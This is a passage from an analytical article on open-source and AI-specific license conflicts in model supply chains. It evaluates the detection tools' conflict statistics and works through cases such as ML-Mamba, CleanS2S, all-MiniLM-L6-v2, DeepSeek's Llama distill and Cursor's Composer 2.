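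Under this definition, two licenses that each require a separate notice don't conflict, because a distributor can include both. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a lawyer might still advise against the combination, since many separate notices are hard to manage and easy to get wrong.

Their tool, LicenseRec, looks up each pair of licenses in a compatibility matrix, which is a table with a stored answer for every pair. For traditional software licenses, it uses the matrix of the Open Source Automation Development Lab (OSADL), an industry group. OSADL's *Open Source License Checklists* explain the rules behind that matrix. They call the license of the combined work the leading license, and they assume that a pair is compatible in any of three cases:

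- One of the licenses explicitly says so.
- Neither license has a copyleft clause.
- Only the leading license has a copyleft clause, and the other imposes no obligation that the leading license rules out.

Two licenses are incompatible if either one states that they are, if one imposes an obligation that the other doesn't allow, or if both have copyleft clauses and neither makes an exception for the other.

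Jewitt and colleagues extended LicenseRec with Creative Commons' official compatibility rules and their own analysis of AI-specific licenses. They found that these licenses commonly require an application to include the model's terms, even if the application's own code is under another license. The extended tool therefore reports a conflict when an MIT-licensed application uses an OpenRAIL or Llama model.

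That addition goes beyond the original definition. The MIT license doesn't prohibit including a model's terms, so no duty conflicts with a prohibition. LicenseRec has found a duty that the developer may have left out. This is worth checking, but a developer can fix it by adding a file, whereas nobody can comply with two contradictory licenses.

Older license compatibility matrices have no entries for AI-specific licenses. The PeaTMOSS paper (2024) presents a dataset of 281,638 models and 28,575 GitHub projects, and checks the licenses with a matrix for ordinary open-source software. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes ModelGo, also from 2024, as one of the first practical license checkers for machine learning. ModelGo is designed for projects that mix code, data and models under different kinds of license.

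The checker by Han and colleagues applies eight rules to families of models. One rule looks for missing or inconsistent license labels. Another follows restrictive terms from a base model through its descendants and reports any descendant that lacks them.

### Testing MIT against Apache-2.0 by hand

ML-Mamba is a good test case because its licenses are very common. It is a multimodal language model, meaning one that handles more than text, built on the Mamba-2 architecture (Huang, Pan et al., 2024). Its code on GitHub is under the MIT license and loads two models that are under Apache-2.0.

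You can mark the two licenses by hand in a few minutes using summaries such as FOSSA's *Open Source Licenses 101* and TLDRLegal's *MIT License (Expat)*. The last two columns of the table below show the results of applying LiAgent's rule in both orders.

| Term | MIT | Apache-2.0 | MIT project using an Apache-2.0 model | Apache-2.0 project using an MIT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribute, modify, sell, sublicense | *can* | *can* | Compatible | Compatible |
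| Include copyright notice | *must* | *must* | Compatible | Compatible |
| Include license text | *must* | *must* | Compatible | Compatible |
| State changes | Silent, so *can* | *must* | Conflict | Compatible |
| Include NOTICE file | Silent, so *can* | *must* | Conflict | Compatible |
| Use contributors' patents | Silent, so *cannot* | *can* | Compatible | Conflict |

The rule flags ML-Mamba because the MIT license doesn't require people to state changes or pass on a NOTICE file. Wang and colleagues also mention the difference in patent terms, but in their table this causes a conflict only when Apache-2.0 work is built on MIT-licensed work, because Apache-2.0 grants a patent license that MIT doesn't mention. ML-Mamba's supply chain also contains this order, since the two Apache-2.0 models were trained on MIT-licensed datasets.

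The rule also doesn't flag the duty to include the license text, because both licenses are marked *must* for it. But each license requires its own text, so someone who distributes the Apache-2.0 models with only a copy of the MIT license hasn't met the Apache-2.0 duty.

The result depends on who assigns the marks. *Free and Open Source License Summary* (2021), from the American law firm Crowell & Moring, says Apache-2.0 users must "disclose source". The license guide from GÉANT, which runs Europe's research network, says they don't have to. GÉANT is right, since Apache-2.0 lets people distribute compiled programs without their source code. Using the law firm's mark would add another false conflict to the table. The requirement to disclose source caused more conflicts than any other term in Xu and colleagues' main study, with 7,186 across 1,846 projects, so a wrong mark there could distort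 a large survey.

### Why license guides call the pair compatible

Most published license guidance treats MIT and Apache-2.0 as compatible. Under OSADL's rules, they are compatible because neither has a copyleft clause, and GÉANT calls them compatible in both directions. The Free Software Foundation considers both compatible with GPLv3, so a GPLv3 program can contain code under both.

FOSSA's *License compatibility checker* also marks an MIT library in an Apache-2.0 project as compatible. FOSSA, which sells license-checking software, runs TLDRLegal, the website where Wang and colleagues got their marks for ordinary licenses. The same company's information therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on the rule applied.

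The test in these guides is whether one distributor can meet every duty. Someone who packages ML-Mamba with its models can put the MIT text with the code, put the Apache-2.0 text and any NOTICE file with the models, and mark any model files they have changed. The MIT license doesn't forbid any of this, and it doesn't need to repeat the Apache duties, which already apply to anyone who distributes the models.

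The Apache Software Foundation explains that the NOTICE requirement exists to keep attribution in derivative works in some form. The requirement doesn't make the whole product Apache-licensed. The European Commission's *EUPL compatible open source licences* similarly finds nothing in the Apache license that prevents releasing a larger work under the EUPL, the European Union's open-source license.

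Including someone else's MIT-licensed component in an Apache-2.0 project doesn't create a patent conflict either. Apache-2.0's patent license covers only each contributor's own work, so it promises users nothing about patents held by the component's author.

Even LiDetector reports a conflict between MIT and Apache-2.0 only when one of them is the project's license, which it takes to cover the whole product. When it compares two components inside a project, it reports a conflict only if one license requires an action that the other forbids, and MIT and Apache-2.0 never differ in that way.

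*LiResolver* (2023) presents a later tool that uses a license's location to work out how much it covers. A similar approach would suit ML-Mamba, which has an MIT file in its code repository and Apache-2.0 labels on its model pages.

LiAgent's warning can still be useful as a reminder about notices. Someone who reads only ML-Mamba's MIT file might change one of the models and redistribute it without stating the change. That person would break the model's license, but ML-Mamba's developer wouldn't have done anything wrong by choosing MIT for the code.

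### What the 52% figure contains

Wang and colleagues tested 68,778 supply chains. Of these, 37,883 run from an application to a model, and the other 30,895 continue to a training dataset. They found at least one conflict in 35,726 chains, or 52%. For this count, they used TLDRLegal's marks for 124 ordinary licenses and marked 16 AI-specific licenses by hand, so the figure doesn't depend on how accurately LiAgent reads license texts.

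The figure isn't unusually high for software. *Exploring Large Language Models for Analyzing Open Source License Conflicts* cites research that found conflicts in 53% of open-source software, and Xu and colleagues found them in 72.91% of the popular Python projects they studied. The methods differ too much for a close comparison, but the figures don't show that software with language models has more license conflicts than other software.

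Wang and colleagues list the ten most common conflicting pairs for each type of link. Adding up those pairs shows what the tool mostly found:

| Type of conflicting pair | Application and model | Model and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| One side has no license | 61.8% | 36.8% |
| MIT with Apache-2.0, in either order | 22.9% | 14.8% |
| GPL application with an MIT or Apache-2.0 model | 2.2% | None in the top ten |
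| MIT or Apache-2.0 model with CC BY data | None in the top ten | 17.7% |
| Apache-2.0 model with CC0 data | None in the top ten | 5.3% |
| Apache-2.0 model with share-alike or non-commercial data | None in the top ten | 6.7% |
| Pairs outside the top ten | 13.0% | 18.7% |

At least 84.7% of the conflicts between applications and models therefore involve a missing license or a pairing of MIT with Apache-2.0. An application that ships a model with no license has a real problem, because nobody has given permission to copy the model. When the application itself has no license, its users lack permission to copy the code, but that doesn't conflict with the model's license, because the developer hasn't granted them any right that the model's owner withholds. Unlicensed applications account for at least 40.0% of the conflicts between applications and models.

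That share could be as high as 50.2% because of an apparent error in the published list. An unlicensed application with an MIT model appears twice, at 14.27% and at 10.16%. The second entry is probably meant to be an MIT application with an unlicensed model, which is otherwise missing from the list. The total for missing licenses is the same either way.

The 2.2% for GPL applications is also doubtful, since version 3 of the GPL lets people include MIT and Apache-2.0 code. The 5.3% for data under CC0 is doubtful too. Creators use CC0 to give up their copyright as far as the law allows. It doesn't include patent rights, which is probably why it conflicts with Apache-2.0 under the rule, but a dataset of customer questions is unlikely to involve any patents.

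The pairs most likely to cause legal trouble are models labeled Apache-2.0 but trained on share-alike or non-commercial data. They make up 6.7% of the conflicts between models and datasets, and even these are conflicts only if the dataset's terms apply to the trained model.

Wang and colleagues also list percentages for pairs of models and base models, but these may be based on very few cases. Each percentage is a multiple of 1/49, so the list could cover as few as 49 conflicts. Apache-2.0 models built on Llama 2 make up 4.08%, which would be two conflicts out of 49.

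### Why three matrices give 35.5%, 3.2% and 1.1%

Jewitt and colleagues tested LicenseRec on data from April 2025. They took 9,112 models with more than 20 likes on Hugging Face, searched GitHub for code that used them, and compared each model's license with the code's license wherever LicenseRec recognized both. They then compared LicenseRec's results with those of the European Commission's matrix and the PeaTMOSS matrix.

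| Link | LicenseRec | European Commission | PeaTMOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to repository | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Dataset to repository | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

The large gap in the second row comes mostly from models with AI-specific licenses used in repositories with permissive licenses. These account for 109,214 (84.9%) of the 128,568 conflicts LicenseRec found among 362,424 links between models and repositories. Without those conflicts, LicenseRec's rate would fall to 5.3%, fairly close to the European Commission's 3.2%.

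LicenseRec's first row contains few conflicts of that kind. The most common conflict there is a permissively licensed model trained on share-alike data (37.4% of conflicts), followed by a permissively licensed model trained on non-commercial data (18.8%). The European Commission's matrix covers these licenses better than it covers OpenRAIL or Llama licenses, so its result is closer to LicenseRec's.

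The 35.5% figure is better evidence about AI-specific licenses than the two lower figures, because a matrix that omits the Llama license can't be used to find conflicts with it. But the 35.5% includes many repositories whose license labels may be accurate. LicenseRec checks whether a program loads a model, not whether the repository contains a copy of the weights. If the repository contains only code, its MIT license can be correct for everything in it.

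Some of these code-only projects will still have failed to meet a duty, such as telling users to follow OpenRAIL-M's restrictions. Other projects may have met the duty in a way LicenseRec didn't detect. It scans a repository's license and notice files, so it could miss a README sentence that links to the model's license. The 109,214 conflicts are best treated as repositories to check, and the studies don't show how many of those repositories contain weights.

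The 25.0% for datasets and repositories is even harder to interpret. An application that downloads its model contains neither the weights nor the training data, so there is only a weak case that the share-alike license of a dataset two steps upstream covers the application's code. *Open Source, Hidden Costs* (2025), a review of research on license management, calls the definition of derivative works the most important concept in detecting non-compliance. LicenseRec doesn't determine whether an application is a derivative work of a model or a dataset.

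LicenseRec's figures also leave out every link with a missing or unrecognized license, and such links make up most of the conflicts Wang and colleagues found between applications and models. The 52% and the 35.5% therefore mostly count different things. LiAgent flags a conflict between MIT and Apache-2.0, which LicenseRec treats as compatible. LicenseRec's main finding is about AI-specific licenses, which make up little of LiAgent's total.

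Links between models give clearer evidence, because a fine-tuned model contains an altered version of its base model's weights. Han and colleagues checked 908,449 models with a known parent or descendant. They found that 50.6% had a missing, unknown or inconsistent license label, and 13.2% had lost restrictive terms from an upstream model. In 8.05% of fine-tuning links, the new model had a permissive license although its parent's license was restrictive.

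Adapters mostly lost their license information, with 56.67% lacking a license compared with 4.49% of their parent models. For fine-tuned models, Han and colleagues suggest that people who have spent money and effort on fine-tuning may wrongly believe they can choose any license for the result. They describe their rules as signs of risk that still need legal review.

### How often license terms disappear

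In their July 2026 study of license laundering, Jewitt and colleagues sorted licenses into categories, such as permissive, copyleft and share-alike, and checked whether each category was still present further down the chain. This is a simpler test than checking whether the licenses are compatible. They call it laundering when a component with no license leads to one with a definite license, or when one category of license replaces another.

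Researchers traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one component had no declared license. Among chains that started with an unlicensed dataset, 88.8% led to a licensed model, while 24.9% of all chains with a licensed model ended at an unlicensed application.

The study reached 62.3% by counting the label "other" as no license, although many models with that label have a custom license. The figure also depends heavily on a few popular datasets. The top 10% of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a licensed model followed an unlicensed dataset. ImageNet-1K, a collection of labeled images, alone reached 1,709 applications. If its owners declared a license, the figure would drop without any change to those applications.

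For chains in which every component had a license, the study measured how often the dataset's license category was kept through to the application. Permissive licenses were kept in 95.1% of cases, while every category with stronger obligations was kept in less than 7%. Share-alike terms, for example, applied to the dataset in 15,678 chains but to the application in only 739 of them (4.7%).

| License category | Kept from dataset to model | Kept from model to application |
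|---|---|---|
| AI-specific | 55.8% | 4.2% |
| Copyleft | 0.9% | 39.0% |

AI-specific licenses mostly disappear when an application uses the model, and copyleft licenses when someone trains it. Jewitt and colleagues point out that application developers have decades of experience with copyleft and tools for handling it, but nothing similar for rules about how people may use a model.

The gap between the 95.1% and 7% survival rates partly reflects what developers would choose anyway. In the LicenseRec data, 90.6% of repository license entries were permissive. If developers picked licenses without looking upstream, a permissive dataset would still lead to a permissive application about nine times in ten, and a share-alike dataset would rarely lead to a share-alike application. The survival rates fit this explanation well and suggest that upstream licenses have little influence on an application's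 license.

The scan results don't measure how many developers broke a license. An MIT application that correctly tells users about its model's OpenRAIL license could still be counted as having lost the OpenRAIL category if the scanner recorded only MIT. Keeping a permissive license label doesn't prove compliance, because the required notices may be missing.

Of the chains with complete license information, 37.5% lost at least one category: 23.9% only between the dataset and the model, 5.5% only between the model and the application, and 8.1% at both steps. Comparing only the application's license with the model's would therefore miss most of these losses.

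### How accurate the tools are

LiDetector uses a trained language-processing model to find the 23 terms in a license, then analyzes the grammar of each sentence to choose each term's mark. LiAgent gives the whole license to a large language model, along with a description of each term and some examples. The model returns the terms it finds, their marks and the sentences that support them. If it gives a term two different marks, a second agent rereads the license and tries to resolve the contradiction, for up to three rounds.

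Wang and colleagues compared the tools using F1, a score that combines two measures. Precision ($P$) is the share of the tool's answers that are correct, and recall ($R$) is the share of the correct answers that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

| Tool | 124 open-source licenses | 16 AI-specific licenses |
|---|---|---|
| LiAgent, using DeepSeek-V3 | 88% | 89% |
| LiDetector | 76% | 81% |
| Older text-matching method | 61% | 42% |

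LiAgent was also tested on licenses altered by changing the mark for one term. It scored 86% on the altered open-source licenses and 88% on the altered AI-specific ones, so it wasn't just recalling the standard texts. LiAgent used models from 2024 and early 2025, and a current model might do better.

These scores measure whether a tool found the right terms and marked them correctly, not whether the conflicts it reports are legally correct. A tool with a perfect score would still flag ML-Mamba, because that problem comes from the rule for comparing marks. Reading mistakes also matter, since one wrong mark can create a false conflict or hide a real one.

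Xu and colleagues tested LiDetector's final results on 200 projects. Three of them and a lawyer prepared the correct answers by deciding which projects had incompatible licenses. LiDetector flagged 169 projects, of which 17 were false alarms, and it missed 4 others. Three older tools flagged between 71 and 169 of the 200. But the four reviewers used LiDetector's definition of incompatibility, so the test shows how well the tool applies that definition, not whether courts or license owners would agree.

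Developers' reactions are a more independent check, although a small one. Wang and colleagues told projects about 60 conflicts that LiAgent had found. Developers confirmed 11, denied 9 and had not answered the other 40 reports when the study was written. Those who didn't reply may have had different views from those who did. The sample also wasn't random, because the team chose popular, active projects with problems that changing the license information could fix.

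In all 11 confirmed cases, an MIT or Apache-2.0 component depended on something under an AI-specific or Creative Commons license. None involved a missing license or a pairing of MIT with Apache-2.0, the conflicts that dominate the 52%.

### Applying the tests to ShopChat

ShopChat's chain has four links to test. LiAgent and LicenseRec would treat them differently, and each result leaves the developer with something to decide.

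| Link | LiAgent's rule | LicenseRec | What the developer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT application and Apache-2.0 model | Conflict | No conflict | Whether ShopChat ships the weights and needs to include notices |
| Apache-2.0 model and restricted base model | Depends on terms other than the banned uses | Conflict | Which restrictions apply to ShopChat and its users |
| Apache-2.0 model and non-commercial conversations | Conflict | Conflict | Whether the non-commercial term reaches the trained model |
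| Apache-2.0 model and unlicensed forum posts | Conflict | Left out of its counts | Whether an exception covers the training and whether the weights contain the posts |

The link to the base model is the most important. A tool that compares only neighboring components would miss it, because it would check ShopChat only against the fine-tuned model's Apache-2.0 label. The fine-tuner had no right to apply that label to the base model's part of the weights, so the developer should also check ShopChat directly against the base model's license.

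## Supply chains worked through from dataset to application

ShopChat is invented, but real projects have all of its problems. Each of the five examples below covers the components, their terms, what triggers those terms, whether the license label is accurate, and how to fix it if it isn't. The first two come from the 11 conflicts that developers confirmed to Wang and colleagues. Developers had fixed eight of the 11 by the time the study came out, but the study doesn't describe the fixes.

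### An MIT image editor on an OpenRAIL model

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) presented a way to fine-tune an image generator so that it stops drawing a chosen thing, such as nudity or one artist's style. The paper's GitHub project, erasing, is one of the confirmed cases. It had an MIT license and loaded Stable Diffusion v1.4, an image model under the CreativeML Open RAIL-M license.

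Bau Lab publishes the code for *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* on GitHub and the fine-tuned weights on its own website. The README for the weights lists one file with nudity erased and six with art styles erased, including Van Gogh's and Thomas Kinkade's, but it doesn't include a license. Each file replaces only the U-Net, the part of Stable Diffusion that turns random noise into a picture. The sample code downloads the other parts from the original model's page, so anyone who runs an erased model needs files from both the lab's website and that page.

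In September 2022, the original model's license label was still "other". Hugging Face employee julien-c proposed changing it to "creativeml-openrail-m" in *Update license metadata to link to actual creativeml-openrail-m license* (2022), and the model's page now has that label.

CompVis' license text, *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), requires distributors to pass on the use restrictions with the model and its derivatives, but not with the source code and scripts that accompany the model. The case for exempting code that other people wrote to load the model is at least as strong. MIT is therefore an accurate label for the erasing repository if it contains only code. It almost certainly does, because the repository was 7.54 MB in December 2024 and a single U-Net file for this model takes up gigabytes.

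The fine-tuned U-Nets can't be released under the MIT license alone. They are altered copies of the original weights, so whoever publishes them must meet the usual OpenRAIL duties. Erasing nudity may make the model safer, but all the license's use restrictions still apply. Someone could still use the model to make pictures that harass a person, which the license forbids.

Bau Lab also put a demo on Hugging Face under an MIT label. The label may be accurate for the demo's code, but the terms for visitors also need to include the model's restrictions.

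CompVis's license requires users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model", which is awkward for researchers who need the version a 2023 paper used to reproduce its results. It's unclear whether a later Stable Diffusion release counts as a new version of the same model, so a short explanation in the README would be a sensible precaution.

The same lab's sliders project, also on the list of confirmed cases, publishes adapters. Each slider adjusts one feature of a picture, such as a person's age. According to *Concept Sliders for Precise Control of Diffusion Models*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software, the code was under the MIT license in September 2024 and the README linked to trained sliders for Stable Diffusion XL. Wang and colleagues give the upstream license as OpenRAIL++. That license covers works based on the model in much the same way,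 so the cautious choice is to publish the sliders with its restrictions. The code can also train sliders for FLUX-1, and those would need to follow that model's terms.

This license has several names, which could confuse someone comparing a scanner's report with a model card. Its text is titled "CreativeML Open RAIL++-M", but ScanCode LicenseDB, the scanner's catalogue, lists it as the *BigScience Open RAIL-M2 License*. LicenseDB categorizes it as "Proprietary Free", so a company that automatically approves only permissive licenses would at least review it.

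Both projects can keep their MIT licenses. The README could include a line such as "Code: MIT. Weights: CreativeML Open RAIL-M", naming the correct license for the sliders. The lab would also put a copy of the license next to the weights and link to the restrictions from the demo. Wang and colleagues record both conflicts as fixed, probably by a change like this.

Applications rarely record a model's restrictions in their own license information. Jewitt and colleagues looked at 321 licensed applications that use StarCoder, a code-writing model with an AI-specific license. A license scanner found no AI-specific license in 314 of them.

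### An Apache-2.0 application on a non-commercial model

OpenDILab's *CleanS2S* is a voice assistant that converses in Chinese. To run it, a developer downloads three speech recognition models and one speech synthesis model, and connects over the internet to a language model, by default DeepSeek's. An optional version also searches the web, using an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings and find the most relevant results.

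The code is under Apache-2.0. OpenDILab states at the end of the README that the project uses Jina AI's embedding model jina-embeddings-v3 under CC BY-NC 4.0. It tells users to comply with both licenses and not to use Jina's model commercially.

Wang and colleagues reported this pair of licenses as a conflict and list it as fixed. The fix is probably the notice in the README. If so, neither license changed, and a tool that compares only license labels would still report a conflict. But a company can now learn about the restriction before it builds a product. The developers of dingo, another project on the list, fixed a conflict between the same two licenses.

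Jewitt and colleagues describe an application, ai-gradio, that loads the language model SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, which is also under CC BY-NC 4.0. The application has no declared license, and commercial users get no warning that the model's license prohibits commercial use.

The non-commercial limit applies to any use of Jina's model, even on a private server. A user could easily breach the limit with tasks like those in CleanS2S's README, where OpenDILab compares the assistant's sales pitches for Bobbi Brown and MAC foundation with and without retrieved material. A cosmetics shop that wrote its advertisements this way with Jina's model would be using it for commercial advantage.

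The basic version of the assistant may not need Jina's model, because the command that starts it doesn't specify an embedding model. Only the search version requires one, and the README suggests all-MiniLM-L6-v2. A company could probably run the basic version commercially without breaking Jina's license, once it has checked that nothing else in the code loads the model. It would still have to check the licenses of the four speech models and DeepSeek's terms of service. The repository also includes sample voice recordings for the assistant to imitate, and the company should find out whether the speakers agreed to that.

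Changing the application's license wouldn't solve the problem. If OpenDILab moved its code from Apache-2.0 to CC BY-NC 4.0, LiAgent would stop reporting a conflict because the code and the model would have the same license. But users would lose the right to sell OpenDILab's code and gain no rights in Jina's model. Moving the code to MIT wouldn't change the model's terms either. Only Jina AI, or someone it has authorized, can permit commercial use of the model.

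A developer who wants a commercial release can ask Jina AI for a license or remove the model from the default setup. *The weights were MIT. The training data wasn't* (PHP Boy Scout, 2026) describes the second approach in krites, a program that helps photographers sort their pictures. Krites originally used a non-commercial model to check whether people's eyes were open. The default version now uses components under Apache-2.0 and MIT for this check, and users who want the old model have to select it.

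OpenDILab could make a similar change by using all-MiniLM-L6-v2 by default and offering Jina's model as an option. It could then limit the notice to people who choose Jina's model. In its current notice, OpenDILab tells every user to comply with both licenses, including users who never load that model.

### all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and its 21 datasets

Replacing Jina's model with Sentence Transformers' *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* would replace a definite restriction with an uncertain one. The replacement is labeled Apache-2.0 and lists 21 training datasets. Jewitt and colleagues found that nine of these datasets have no declared license and three have share-alike terms. They also found 1,656 GitHub applications that use *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*.

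Sentence Transformers disclosed far more than most publishers do, but tracing the datasets still takes work. It lists 12 of the 21 without an owner, such as "eli5" and "wikihow". Eight more come from a single Hugging Face account called embedding-data. Some of their names, including "simple-wiki" and "flickr30k-captions", suggest that the account repackaged material from elsewhere. The metadata also has no `base_model` entry, so a tool that relies on that field would miss the model this one started from.

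The nine datasets without a declared license need the closest review. Some may have a license on their original websites, as the Data Provenance Initiative found for many datasets. Others may contain text by people who never agreed to its reuse. The list includes datasets named after Yahoo Answers and Stack Exchange, where users write the questions and answers.

The datasets' effect on the model depends on how the law treats training, and courts have not settled that question. Under four possible views, the results would be:

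| View of training | Nine datasets with no declared license | Three share-alike datasets | Apache-2.0 label on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair use or another exception covers the training | The trainer needed no permission | The share-alike duty doesn't arise | Accurate for any rights the publisher holds |
| Training needs permission, but the weights contain no copies of the data | The trainer made unlawful copies unless there was permission elsewhere | The licenses allow the training, and nobody shares an adaptation | Accurate for users, though the trainer could face a claim |
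| The weights contain copies of some works | Anyone who copies the weights also copies those works | The share-alike terms apply to the works inside the weights | Doesn't cover those works |
| The whole model is an adaptation of its training data | The model itself is unauthorized | The model must be under a share-alike license | Wrong |

The first view is the most favorable to the model's users, and the June 2025 rulings in California support it. The ROSS decision makes that view less certain for an embedding model than for a chatbot. Like ROSS's search tool, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was trained partly on questions paired with answers, and it doesn't generate text, so the Third Circuit's distinction between ROSS's tool and generative AI doesn't help its users.

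However, a general model for comparing sentences doesn't compete with Yahoo Answers or wikiHow the way ROSS wanted to compete with Westlaw. If a company trained a similar model on a rival's question-and-answer data to build a competing search service, its position would be much closer to ROSS's.

The third view fits all-MiniLM-L6-v2 poorly. The model produces only numbers, so nobody can prompt it to continue a text the way people did with song lyrics in the Munich case against OpenAI. A developer can't use the memorization test suggested for ShopChat either. Someone who wrote a forum post would need other evidence that the weights contain it.

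The fourth view is closest to that of Jewitt and colleagues, who call the chain an example of license laundering. They treat share-alike terms as binding on any derivative and say those terms disappear under the Apache-2.0 label. If they are right, relabeling the model may not be enough. Their share-alike group includes two software licenses, the LGPL and MPL, as well as CC BY-SA, so the three datasets could require different licenses. Relabeling also couldn't provide permission for the nine unlicensed datasets. But for their view to hold, courts would have to accept that a model is an adaptation of every dataset behind it, and the judge in *Kadrey* rejected a similar argument.

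Two of the conflicts confirmed to Wang and colleagues were between an Apache-2.0 model and its training data. The publisher of deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection, which was trained on non-commercial data, fixed the conflict. The publisher of text2vec-base-chinese, which was trained on CC BY data, had not done so when the study came out.

An application that only downloads all-MiniLM-L6-v2 can keep its own license under all four views, because its code contains neither the model nor the data. The model's Apache-2.0 label is a reasonable basis for using the model commercially in the United States, but the developer should record that the datasets' terms are unresolved. A very cautious company could choose an embedding model whose training data all have clear licenses, if it can find one that works well enough.

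PHP Boy Scout gives an example of such a record from krites, which uses two models to fill in the background when someone removes an object from a photo. One model is under Apache-2.0 and the other under MIT, but both were trained on Places2, an image dataset whose terms forbid commercial use and redistribution. The developer recorded this in a notice file, and the feature stays off until the user changes the `remove.accept_licence_risk` setting.

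That setting makes the problem hard to miss, but a user who accepts the risk can't give permission on behalf of the dataset's owner. The developer also found that the copy of the MIT model that krites downloads has no license file. The plan is to make a new copy from the original project and keep the license with it.

### A DeepSeek model built on Llama

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and six smaller models trained to imitate it. DeepSeek made the smaller models by fine-tuning four models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama family on examples it had prepared with R1.

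The largest of the six, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, therefore has two sources. It was trained to imitate the reasoning style of R1, which is MIT-licensed and open for anyone to imitate. Its weights are fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which is under the Llama 3.3 license.

DeepSeek mentions both the MIT and Llama 3.3 licenses on its model card, in a passage reproduced on the hosting company DeepInfra's page, *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B*. DeepSeek first licenses the code and weights under MIT and allows any modifications and derivative works. It then describes the 70B model as derived from Llama 3.3 and "originally licensed under llama3.3 license".

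The better reading of the passage is that MIT covers DeepSeek's changes and the Llama license still covers the rest. A reader could take "originally" to mean that MIT has replaced Meta's terms, but DeepSeek can license only its own contribution. Replacing Meta's terms would require separate permission from Meta, which the passage doesn't mention.

Someone who skipped that passage could easily miss Meta's terms. In early 2025, the license label on DeepSeek's Hugging Face page was "mit", and the LICENSE file was 1.06 kB, which is about the length of the MIT license and far too short to include Meta's.

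Other companies have labeled these models differently. Unsloth AI labels its quantized copy of the 70B model, *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B-unsloth-bnb-4bit*, as "llama3.3". NVIDIA offers the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model under its own model license. NVIDIA's page for the model also lists MIT and the Llama 3.1 license and includes the words "Built with Llama". A developer could therefore find three different license descriptions for closely related weights.

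NVIDIA's list is the most useful for someone building a product, because it includes the terms of every company that contributed to the weights. The page still needs checking against other sources. NVIDIA gives the base model as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while DeepSeek names the version without instruction training. Both versions have the same license, so the difference doesn't affect the result here.

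Anyone who ships the 70B model or offers a product containing it must meet the usual Llama license obligations, including displaying "Built with Llama". The model's name breaks Meta's naming rule because DeepSeek put "Llama" near the end instead of at the beginning. Unsloth corrected the license label on its copy but kept DeepSeek's word order in the name.

The naming rule could affect a developer who never distributes the 70B model itself. Suppose ShopChat's developer uses that model to write thousands of practice conversations, trains a small chatbot on them and publishes the chatbot. DeepSeek's MIT terms allow this and set no conditions on the chatbot's name. Under Meta's terms, the name would have to begin with "Llama" because the developer trained the chatbot on a Llama model's output.

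A developer might argue that copyright doesn't protect the weights and that they never accepted Meta's terms. Basing a product on that argument would be unwise, since displaying "Built with Llama" takes very little effort.

The MIT label is accurate for DeepSeek's work but misleading for the whole model. A distributor can fix this by including both licenses and Meta's notice, but only DeepSeek can correct the model's name in the original release.

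A developer who doesn't want Meta's terms can choose one of the four Qwen-based models instead. Their base models were under Apache-2.0, so a distributor needs to include the Apache text and any existing notices along with DeepSeek's MIT license. There is no use policy or naming rule to follow.

### Cursor's Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 on March 19, 2026. In the launch post, Cursor presented it as its own model and didn't name a base model. Users soon found references to Kimi, the model family of the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

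Kimi K2.5 has a modified MIT license much like Kimi K2's. A commenter quotes its added sentence in the discussion thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*. Both licenses set the same thresholds, including $20 million in monthly revenue, but products above them must display "Kimi K2.5" under the new license and "Kimi K2" under the earlier one, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces. A company should therefore take the wording from the license for the version it uses.

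Cursor appears to exceed the revenue threshold. The company announced in November 2025 that its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion, or about $83 million a month, which is more than four times the threshold.

That figure covers Cursor as a whole. The license's threshold of $20 million a month seems to apply to Cursor rather than to Composer 2 alone, because the license refers to a product with a user interface, and people use Composer 2 through Cursor's. The company could still argue that Composer 2 is the "product" and earns less than the threshold, but it hasn't published separate revenue for Composer 2.

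Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest went into Cursor's own training. This helps explain why Cursor considered the model its own, but it doesn't affect the license. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5's weights, and the license's added sentence covers derivative works no matter how small the original model's share is.

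Cursor said it complied with the license through its inference partner, Fireworks AI, which runs the model on its servers. According to eWeek, Moonshot's Kimi account supported this, saying that Cursor had used the model through Fireworks as part of an authorized commercial partnership.

If the public license were Cursor's only permission to use the model, hosting through Fireworks wouldn't remove the display duty, because the name has to appear in the product's interface, which Cursor controls. But a model's owner can offer some customers different terms, and Moonshot's statement suggests that it had done so here, directly or through Fireworks. The companies haven't published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether it waived, changed or kept the display duty.

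Moonshot's statement is still strong evidence that Cursor had permission to use the model, since Moonshot is the company that could have complained. It is weaker evidence that Cursor was allowed to leave Kimi's name out of its interface. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to mention Kimi in the launch post, but a credit there wouldn't satisfy a license that requires one in the interface.

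Other companies can't rely on Cursor's arrangement. A business that downloads Kimi K2.5, fine-tunes it and earns more than $20 million a month from the product must display the name "Kimi K2.5" unless it has its own agreement with Moonshot. If it uses a hosting company, it should ask for written confirmation that Moonshot has authorized the arrangement and that the display requirement doesn't apply. Without that confirmation, displaying the name prominently is much simpler. A smaller company should check its revenue and user numbers regularly.

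### The five verdicts

The first column of results covers a developer who publishes the application's code without the model. The other two cover a developer who ships the weights and one who runs the model as part of a paid service.

| Chain | Code-only release | Bundled weights | Commercial hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
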